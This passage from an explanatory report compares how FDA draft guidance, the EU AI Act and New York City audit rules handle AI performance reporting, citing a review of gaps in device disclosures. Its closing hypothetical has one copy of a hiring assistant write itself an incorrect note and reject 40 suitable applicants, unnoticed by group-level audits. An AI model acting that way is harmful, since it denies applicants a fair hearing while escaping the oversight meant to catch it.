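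For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance in January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that makers report performance for subgroups such as sex, age and race, and across clinical sites and equipment. FDA guidance is not binding, and public reporting before this draft was sparse. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the public summaries for 692 devices. Only 3.6% gave study participants' race or ethnicity, and 81.6% didn't give their ages. Makers may have given the FDA more information than they published, but a hospital choosing a device sees only the public version.

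None of these texts requires anyone to publish results for each item, each deployment or each running copy.

| | Item | Deployment | Running copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Automatic logs of use, but no duty to publish them | Monitoring after release, but no separate test at each site | Safeguards against feedback loops in systems that keep learning |
| New York City | Group totals only | An audit may pool data from several employers | Nothing |
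| FDA draft guidance | Results by subgroup | Results by study site, not for every hospital that buys the device | Nothing |

Suppose an employer in New York runs 20 copies of a hiring assistant, and one copy writes itself an incorrect note and rejects 40 suitable applicants. The audit would include those rejections in its group totals, but the impact ratios would hardly change unless the 40 came mostly from one group.
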